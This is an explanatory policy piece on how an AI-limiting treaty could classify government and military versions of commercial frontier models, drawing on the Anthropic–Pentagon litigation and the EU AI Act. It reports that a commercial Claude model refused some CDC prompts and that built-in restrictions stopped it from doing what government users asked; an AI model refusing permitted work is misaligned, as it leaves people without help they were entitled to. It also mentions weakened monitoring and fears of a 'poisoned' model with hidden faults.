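# How an AI treaty could classify government versions of commercial frontier models

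## Why would a treaty have to classify government versions of AI models?

The companies that build the most capable AI models sell them to the public and also supply them to governments and armed forces. Government customers sometimes get the same model as the public, running on more secure computers, but sometimes the company retrains the model first. A government variant is a commercial model that someone has hosted, configured or retrained for government or military users.

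Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how far companies may develop AI. Many states would probably insist that such a treaty exempt military systems. Its drafters would then have to decide whether a government version of a commercial model counts as a military system or as part of the civilian development that the treaty limits. No binding treaty of this kind exists, and few people have written about this specific question.

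### How a company makes and delivers a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of learned numbers. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the company has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about language, chemistry and military history, but it makes a poor assistant because it only continues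 text.

Post-training is any training that comes after a model's initial training. In fine-tuning, the company adjusts the weights using a smaller, specialised set of data, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies also use post-training to make the model refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. These refusals are one kind of safeguard (a measure that limits what a model will do).

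The remaining steps do not change the weights. The company or its customer can place standing instructions in front of every conversation. Either can add filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. Someone also has to choose where to host the model. The weights are a large file, and any big enough cluster of suitable chips that holds a copy can run the model, whether in a commercial data centre or in a classified facility with no internet connection.

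The same file of weights can serve a hospital and an army at the same time, summarising patient notes for one and summarising intercepted messages and drafting supply plans for the other. An inspector who compared the two copies would find them identical, because the deployments differ only in their instructions, their filters, the buildings they run in and their contracts. If the company has retrained the army's copy, the files do differ, but the army's version still started from the base model's weights, and most of its capabilities may still come from the pre-training run that the hospital also relies on.

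### Why states would ask for a defence carve-out

A carve-out is a provision in a treaty or statute that exempts certain actors, systems or activities from its rules. Carve-outs for defence are already customary in AI policy. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, compares civil AI rules. The broadest frameworks it compares exclude military uses, as do the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI.

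The most obvious motive is secrecy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. An army that opened its model to foreign inspectors might reveal what the model can do, what data went into it and where it fails. Another motive is sovereignty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and argues that an agreement that preserves too little of their freedom of action makes violations more likely. Rivalry is also a motive. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both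 want to avoid a catastrophe but have both professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

A defence exemption is not inevitable. Finke also points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its parties took the danger of nuclear war seriously, so they accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that future treaties may have to govern even very sensitive uses of AI, and they design their verification schemes accordingly. Still, a first draft seems more likely to include some defence exemption, and the treaty would then have to define what that exemption covers.

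### What turns on the classification

Suppose a treaty caps the training of any civilian model at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, requires developers to report large runs, lets inspectors check the reports, and exempts military systems. (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the largest runs to date at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and called for reporting and independent testing of anything larger.) A company spends 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a base model and makes a public version with a little post-training. It spends another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training a second version from the same base for the defence ministry, partly on classified material.

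If the treaty classifies the defence version as a separate military model, those 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP do not count under it. The company does not have to report them or admit inspectors, and the same would be true if it had used ten times as much compute. Some of the gain could also carry over to civilian work, because the engineers learn which methods succeed and the company could train its next public model on the defence version's outputs.

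Government versions also make a treaty harder to verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could prove facts about the computations running on AI chips, describes one possible check. Inspectors would confirm that every publicly available model matches a reported training run, and infer from this that a large secret run is unlikely. That inference doesn't cover defence versions, because they are never released to the public. The study also suggests that verifying government or military data centres could matter even more than verifying commercial ones.

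Rules on use have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring how a model is used requires monitoring every running copy, and proposes keeping the weights in a small number of highly secure places. Nobody outside a closed military facility can monitor an exempt copy inside it. If the company has changed only the hosting, that copy is the same model that monitors are watching everywhere else.

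If the treaty instead counts the defence version as part of the same development as the base model, their total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the company has broken the cap, although neither run exceeded it alone. Civilian inspectors would also have a claim to see classified training data and test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists, among possible treaty rules, a duty to stop developing a model, or running it at scale, while its security risks can't be managed. If that rule covered every version of the model, an army could lose a working tool in the middle of an operation. A general staff would very likely resist this.

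Even without a treaty, rules on commercial models can affect government users to a lesser degree. Cheverton warns that rules on general-purpose models can change what defence users are able to buy, even when those users are exempt, and that a public register of the base models beneath defence tools could help hostile actors who got access to it. Cheverton is writing for the defence community and sees the rules' effect on defence users as a drawback, but someone drafting a treaty to limit frontier AI may want that effect.

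The defence version could also affect how the base model is classified. The company might argue that the base model is itself military, because it trained the model with the defence ministry in mind and the ministry paid part of the bill. If the carve-out covers systems "developed for military purposes", a base model with two purposes arguably qualifies. The 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train it would then not count either, and nor would 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The company could make the civilian public version from this exempt base model with little additional compute.

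Treating the base model as military seems the worst of the possible outcomes for the treaty, because it would exempt the pre-training run, which is the main thing a compute cap exists to limit. Treating the defence version as a separate model would exempt only the extra training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. If each of them held just one defence contract, a loosely worded exemption could cover the entire frontier.

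### Classifying the training or the model

Part of the confusion arises because a treaty might classify either the act of training or the finished model, and proposals contain both kinds of rule. Finke assumes an upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI, which is a rule about training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes the option of restricting frontier models that developers have specialised for military purposes, which applies to the finished model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban its parties from both developing and deploying artificial superintelligence.

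A training run happens once, at known sites, and uses an amount of computation that is measurable in principle. The model has no users during pre-training, so classifying the run as civilian or military means judging intentions. A finished model persists, and people can copy it, retrain it, move it and find new purposes for it years later.

In the case above, a treaty that classifies acts is fairly simple to draft. The base run served both customers and the later run served only the ministry, so the drafters can exempt the later run without exempting the base run. If the treaty classifies models instead, they must decide how to treat a military product that received most of its training in a civilian run. A government version might also differ from the commercial one only in its hosting. No further training has taken place, so a rule about acts has nothing new to classify, but the drafters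 of a rule about models must still decide whether a new building and a new customer are enough to change a model's status.

The choice also affects what inspectors do. They can verify the whole training run or test the resulting model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states might use verification hardware only for the tests if it were scarce. Harack and colleagues treat rules on development and rules on deployment separately. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then. A defence version that analyses documents in a data centre is therefore a more promising candidate for verification than a weapon, at least technically, even though its user is an army.

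A treaty could use three kinds of test to classify a government version. A lineage test classifies a model by the model it was derived from, so a defence version of a civilian base model stays civilian. A compute test classifies a modified model by how much computation the modification used, so the defence version becomes a new model once its further training passes a set amount. A function test classifies a model by its purpose, user, actual use or capabilities, so an army's copy could be military even if its weights match a hospital's exactly. The compute test can determine only whether a model is new, so a treaty that relied on it would still need another rule to determine whether the new model is military.

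### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Diplomats are not close to drafting any of this. In September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, ahead of the December summit of the G20 group of large economies, Washington planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Days later, the group agreed on principles for emerging technologies, which *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026) describes as aimed at faster innovation, investment and growth.

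At a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) recounts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

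That understanding is nearly the opposite of the treaty discussed here, because it covers military use and puts no limit on civilian development. It also avoids the classification problem, since a rule about who decides to launch an operation applies whichever version of a model gave the advice.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: AI that does what people want and that they can stop when it goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami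 in mid-December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. The announcement mentions neither military AI nor limits on training. Independent checks would still raise the question of how to classify government versions, because the experts who examine a developer's base model would need to know whether they may also examine the version it sells to a defence ministry.

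## What do companies change when they make a version for government?

The table sorts government versions into five categories by how much the company has changed the commercial model. The categories have no legal standing, but a treaty's drafters would need to distinguish between them because a treaty could hardly treat a rehosted model and a retrained one alike.

| Degree | What the company changes | Weights | Clearest example |
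|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosting | The computers that store and run the model | Same | ChatGPT Gov |
| 2. Instructions or terms | The standing instructions in front of each conversation, or the uses that the contract allows | Same | The Pentagon's usage policy for Claude |
| 3. Outside safeguards | The filters and monitoring around the model | Same | Claude Mythos, for verified security teams |
| 4. Fine-tuning | The weights, through a fairly small amount of further training | Different | Claude Gov |
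| 5. Large-scale training | The weights, through further training on something like the scale of pre-training, or a new base model | Different | None confirmed |

Real products often combine several of these changes. Claude Gov has its own hosting, its own terms and weaker monitoring as well as retrained weights, so it belongs at degree 4, the highest that applies. The scale measures distance from the base model, not how much a user would notice. Removing a filter could easily matter more to a customer than light fine-tuning.

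For degrees 1 to 3, an inspector with access to both copies could in principle confirm that nobody has retrained the model by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. Two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Different hashes don't prove retraining, because engineers sometimes round a model's numbers to a lower precision so that it runs faster or fits on other chips, and this also changes the file.

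### The same model on other computers

ChatGPT Gov is a clear case of new hosting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) offered American agencies GPT-4o, the company's flagship model at the time, to run in their own part of Microsoft's commercial or government Azure cloud. Hosting the product themselves was meant to help agencies meet security rules such as FedRAMP High, a demanding tier of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. The features were much the same as in the business version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied, and the announcement mentions no retraining.

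OpenAI also described how governments were already using its commercial products. Los Alamos National Laboratory used ChatGPT for scientific research, a Minnesota state office used it for translation, and civil servants in Pennsylvania used it for routine tasks. Since 2024, more than 90,000 federal, state and local users had sent over 18 million messages. The Air Force Research Laboratory was also a user, but much of the work was not military. A treaty exemption for "government systems" would cover civilian uses such as the translation in Minnesota, which armed forces asking for an exemption presumably don't have in mind.

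Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has comparable products. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported in September that the company's latest frontier model had reached Claude for Government, Anthropic's own platform for agencies. The model had arrived a week earlier in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud that serves the US government. Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that any agency requiring FedRAMP High could use the platform. The model kept its commercial name and version number, and nothing in the report suggests that it was trained separately.

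At the end of November, Anthropic added three more models to GovCloud for public-sector security teams that pass its checks. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), this was the first cloud region where approved customers could use Claude Mythos, its most advanced cybersecurity model, on work covered by ITAR, the American export rules for military technology. US citizens operate the region's computers. A commercial model can therefore handle material that American law treats as military without any change to its weights.

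Putting a model on a classified network does not change this by itself. Carlson also said that Mythos and another model, Opus, would become available "on the high side", which generally means in classified environments. If Anthropic copies the commercial weights onto such a network, only the hosting changes. If it retrains them first, the product moves to degree 4, even though it might keep the same name.

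### New instructions and new contract terms

Customers can make degree 2 changes themselves. ChatGPT Gov lets agency employees build and share custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant with their own instructions and reference files. An official could set one up in an afternoon to summarise procurement rules, and a colleague could build another to sort intelligence reports. If a treaty counted every new set of instructions as a new model, its register would fill with custom GPTs.

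Changing the contract takes little technical work, but it led to a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

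In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began negotiating a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote the existing laws.

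The Pentagon's objection was about who controls the military's use of a model. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post reported by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to a model to integrate it into sensitive systems, and that operational control does not belong to a technology company. When Anthropic refused to change its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label from statutes about the sabotage of government systems.

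Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of wanting a veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company never sought a role in approving operations, and that Amodei knew of no case in which the usage limits had obstructed one.

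The dispute was over contract terms. Lin's court found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. As far as the court record shows, signing the Pentagon's version of the contract would have removed two prohibitions and left the model's weights unchanged. If a treaty classified models by the uses their contracts permit, a company and a ministry could change a model's classification from civilian to military by amending the contract.

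### Different safeguards around the same model

On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has much more limited safeguards, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block requests or affect how the model behaves.

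To verify compliance, a treaty might rely on companies to watch for prohibited uses of their models and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. That could work for the commercial version, but the company cannot see the record of how Claude Gov is used, so the duty to report would have to fall on the government that uses it.

Companies also loosen safeguards outside the model for private customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Private security firms can apply for Mythos, as public agencies can, so a loosened filter is poor evidence that a product is military.

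OpenAI's safeguards for defence work are less clear. In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, covering tasks such as health care for service members, the analysis of procurement data and cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. In late February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a further deal to supply the department. In a leaked memo quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on and dismissed it as "safety theater".

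That verdict deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which had just lost the customer in question. The arrangement would still be relevant to a treaty, because if OpenAI itself ran such a layer, it would keep a kind of control over its government deployment that Anthropic does not have over Claude Gov.

### Retrained weights

Refusals trained into a model's weights remain when a company changes the hosting, contract or filters. This is probably the main reason Claude Gov exists. Anthropic told the appeals court that guardrails may make its standard commercial models refuse to work with classified material, and that it trains Claude Gov to handle such material better. An intelligence analyst who works only with classified documents could do little with the commercial version.

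Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 for national security agencies that work in classified environments. It said the models refuse less when handling classified information and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product as saying that it could run in top-secret environments. The California court wrote in a March 2026 order, reprinted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret".

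The improvements in language and document comprehension suggest further training on new data, since removing restrictions would not teach a model a dialect. There is also sworn evidence of fine-tuning, in a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary sympathetic to the company, summarises the declaration. According to this summary, Anthropic first used employees with security clearances to fine-tune Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models, for classified work. Later, on its own initiative and at its own expense, it developed Claude Gov. The summary does not explain how Claude Gov was made, so placing it at degree 4 is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

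In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes that Anthropic described as "fine-tuned on DOD data". The Pentagon therefore supplies training data as well as money. If a treaty covered versions "developed for military purposes", these prototypes would fit that description much better than a commercial model on a secure server.

It is harder to establish which of Claude's ordinary values and refusals remain after the retraining. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described two kinds of restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude. The company prevents it from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to conform to a constitution, a document that sets out the principles and values the company wants it to have. Anthropic's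 *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current text as being for its general-access models, which leaves open what the company trains its specialised models to follow. The Northern District of California listed alignment training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy as the commercial version's three layers of protection, but found only that some of these also exist on Claude Gov.

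Even a retrained version need not be exclusively military. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025 for national security customers. Two months later, according to the same court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced an agreement to deliver it to all three branches of government. That includes civilian agencies, Congress and the judiciary.

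A public health laboratory, like an army, may need a model that refuses less, because both deal with dangerous subjects as part of their job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using a commercial Claude model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. A treaty that treated relaxed refusals as the sign of a military model would also classify the laboratory's model as military.

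Other companies have published less. In June 2025, OpenAI listed "custom models for national security" among its products for government, available on a limited basis. The phrase suggests changed weights, but OpenAI gave no technical detail, and people also use "custom" for a model with new instructions. Degree 4 is a reasonable guess for these models. Google sells Gemini for Government and xAI sells Grok for Government, but the names don't show whether either company has retrained its model.

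### What the companies have not disclosed

No company has confirmed a government variant at degree 5. A company might make one by training a base model further on a huge classified archive, or by training a new model from scratch for a defence ministry. The ministry's training run in the earlier treaty example would also qualify. Anthropic's phrase "custom built" could loosely describe such a model, but the evidence about Claude Gov suggests a much smaller change.

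This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for training compute. It also does not identify the commercial model each Claude Gov model started from, or describe the training data or how much the weights changed. The company did say that the models went through the same safety testing as its other Claude models. That is reassuring about the process, but it does not show that the results were the same, and a model that refuses less should score differently on at least some refusal tests.

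Some of this silence is ordinary commercial secrecy, since frontier companies seldom publish the training compute of their public models either. Some of it is probably the customer's choice, because a foreign intelligence service that saw a list of the dialects in the training data would learn where American analysts were short of linguists.

Outsiders can often recognise changes to hosting, terms and safeguards from announcements, contracts and court filings. They would need the company's training records to tell fine-tuning from large-scale training, which is awkward for a treaty. Comparing the weights of the two versions would not settle the question, because how much the weights changed is a poor guide to how much compute was used. A company could use a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning and still end up with weights close to the original ones.

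### Who controls the model after delivery

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic originally rested on the idea that a supplier keeps control of its model. Michael wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. The Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to support this, and the government did not rebut the evidence Anthropic had submitted against it. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's position that it has no "kill switch".

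A deployed Claude model is also static. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Ramasamy compared this to ordering a cake in a restaurant, where neither the diner nor the chef can adjust the recipe once the cake is served. If baking soda is missing, the kitchen has to bake another one.

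Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so he has a stake in the dispute. But the government relied on his description of its testing in its own argument. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, though he said an audit was under way. The government then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, one with hidden faults trained into it. Lin answered that many IT suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update if they wanted to. She ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

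The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view in September in a separate case under a different statute. It upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary.

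Lin had concluded less from incidents like these. The refusals at the CDC came from a commercial model, and Anthropic then helped fix the problem. From the evidence she had, the episode over a military operation was no more than an Anthropic executive asking a software vendor a question, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object.

The two courts disagree about how far the Pentagon may act on distrust, but their accounts of the technology are consistent. Anthropic has a great deal of influence over Claude Gov during training and almost none after delivery. The D.C. Circuit was worried about training, while the California court was answering a claim about what happens after delivery.

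The loss of control at delivery has at least two consequences for a treaty. First, a company could not carry out an order to withdraw a dangerous model if a copy were already running on a military network. Only the government could switch that copy off, so even a treaty that classified the model as civilian would have to bind the government directly. Second, the government and public versions can become different without anyone modifying the government's copy. If a ministry installs the commercial model in the spring and the company replaces the public version in the summer, the ministry will then be running the same model that the public used in the spring but can no longer get.

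The Pentagon may soon stop using Claude altogether. In March its chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would have ended on 1 September. The California court blocked the designation behind that order, first provisionally and then permanently, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the removal to continue under the other statute. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

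The ruling does not stop Anthropic from selling to the rest of the government. If the Pentagon completes the removal and civilian agencies keep their copies, Claude Gov will lose its main military customer without any change to its weights. A treaty that classified models by their current users might then have to reclassify it as civilian, and change its status again if the Pentagon resumed using it.

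## How do existing AI laws treat military versions of a general-purpose model?

None of the AI laws discussed here caps civilian development as the imagined treaty would. But several exempt defence or national security, so their drafters had to decide what the exemption covers. The EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, and California's SB 53 each set its scope differently.

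### Exclusively military systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without ...". The exclusion applies regardless of who does this, so it covers a contractor that runs software for an army as well as the army itself.

Because the exclusion applies "with or without modification", the five degrees of change in the earlier table don't affect it. An army that uses a commercial chatbot to plan supply convoys is outside the Act for that use, whether the chatbot is unchanged or heavily retrained.

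The word "exclusively" is much more demanding. According to Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, if a company supplies a system for both a military and a civilian purpose, the Act still applies and the company has to make the system comply. (Recitals are numbered statements before a law's articles that guide interpretation but aren't binding.) The same applies if the other purpose is ordinary law enforcement. The army can still use the system, and the Act doesn't cover the army's own use.

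Suppose a company offered European governments a product like Claude Gov. The system would fall outside the Act as long as only defence ministries and intelligence services bought it. If the company then sold the same product to a health ministry and a parliament, much as Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the American government, the system would have mixed purposes and the Act would apply to it, even though its weights had not changed.

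The Act also covers systems that move between military and civilian use. When an army adopts a civilian product, only the army's use is exempt. When someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that system, and recital 24 makes the new user responsible for compliance. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, makes the same point about brief civilian use in Besliu (2026), *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Few hospitals could meet this responsibility if they borrowed a retrained defence model, because its training records belong to the company and its training data may be classified.

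The line between national security and public security, which the AI Act does cover, is also hard to draw. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the lawyer Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats threats to national security as severe and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. Terrorism can be either, and a developer putting a system on the market can't know which kind of threat its customers will be dealing with in two years.

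The same court has long read security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling, it confined the national security exception to government activity that involves no private actor. Article 2(3) covers private actors too, so Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could narrow it to match. Such a ruling would be especially likely to affect government versions of commercial models, because private companies make all of them.

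Recital 24 of the Act lets a company sell one compliant system to both civilian and military customers. The company needs a second system only if it wants to use the exclusion, or if the military customer needs something that could not comply. Vogiatzoglou's conclusion that companies selling to both markets will have to develop at least two types of system, one compliant with the Act and one not, therefore seems too strong. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that building separate systems just to avoid the Act would pay, and suspects that the exclusion may matter more as a show of power than in practice.

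### Whether the exclusion covers models as well as systems

Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, but the Act regulates general-purpose AI *models* separately. A system is roughly what a user operates, such as a chat application with its instructions and filters, and the model is the trained component inside it. The provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must document it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against cyberattack (European Commission, *General FAQ*). These rules became enforceable in August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

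Read literally, the defence exclusion does not release a provider from these duties if it supplies a model only to an army. The Act's scope provision, quoted in Pistillo (2025), *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) summarises the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release as applying to "AI systems or AI models". The legislators therefore named models when they wanted to exclude them, but they named only systems in the defence exclusion.

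There are decent arguments that the exclusion covers models too. Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and recital 24 bases the exclusion on the EU treaties, which make national security each state's own responsibility. Those reasons apply to models as much as to systems. It would be strange if the EU could not regulate an army's targeting software but could demand a technical file on the model inside it.

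Under the EU AI Act, a provider has duties for a general-purpose model only once it places the model on the EU market. A ministry that trained its own model and never offered it to anyone probably would not have done so. A company that sells a model to a ministry looks much more like an ordinary supplier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and supplies that system, with a narrow exception for internal use. If this applied to defence products, selling a military system that the Act excludes could trigger duties for the model inside it. The Commission was not discussing defence, so this is an inference, and a government would certainly contest it.

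Lawyers have written little on the point. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model duties and system duties are distinct, may fall on different companies, and can apply at the same time. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by the compliance software seller Modulos, is more relevant. It discusses civilian products made by defence contractors and concludes that the model duties fall separately on the model's provider. Neither covers a model whose only customers are military, so the question remains open.

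The law is clearer about the civilian version. A company that sells the public version in the EU has placed a general-purpose model on the market, and Article 2(3) does not exempt it just because an army runs another copy. If the army's copy is identical, the company's documentation and tests also describe the army's model. If the company has retrained the army's copy, whether they still do depends partly on the Commission's rule about a model's lifecycle. If the ministry did the retraining, it depends on whether the change was large enough to make the ministry a provider.

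Treaty drafters could use wording like the EU's to address the greatest danger in the earlier example, which was that a company would call its base model military because a defence ministry had helped to pay for it. That claim would fail if the base model also went into a public product, because the model would not be exclusively military.

### Defence and national security in the Council of Europe's convention

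The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems and treats national security differently from national defence.

Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The state may choose to apply it anyway, but if it does not, those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention entirely, without any choice or condition.

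The difference has more to do with the Council of Europe than with AI. Its explanatory report (2024) traces the defence wording to the Council's founding statute, which keeps national defence out of its work. The drafters added that other international law still covers military AI. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption. That is partly fair, because the clause covers private companies as well as agencies, but "blanket exemption" describes the defence clause better.

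A company might train a base model, sell a public version, and fine-tune one copy for an intelligence service and another for an army. The convention's explanatory report lists fine-tuning existing models as a lifecycle activity, so a government could classify each piece of work separately. Fine-tuning for the army falls outside the convention. The government may also leave out the work for the intelligence service, though that work remains subject to human rights law. The report keeps activities involving dual-use systems within the convention insofar as the systems are intended for purposes other than national security, so the convention would still cover the development of the base model for its civilian uses.

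This is close to classifying acts instead of models. One part of it would suit a cap on training badly, however, because Article 3(3) generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. The drafters expected a released system to comply in principle, including in its design and development, but by then the training run is over. A treaty that limits training has to apply before the run starts.

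The explanatory report is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, and the convention leaves each state considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to these companies through the AI Act, so the Act's exclusion may decide many European cases in practice.

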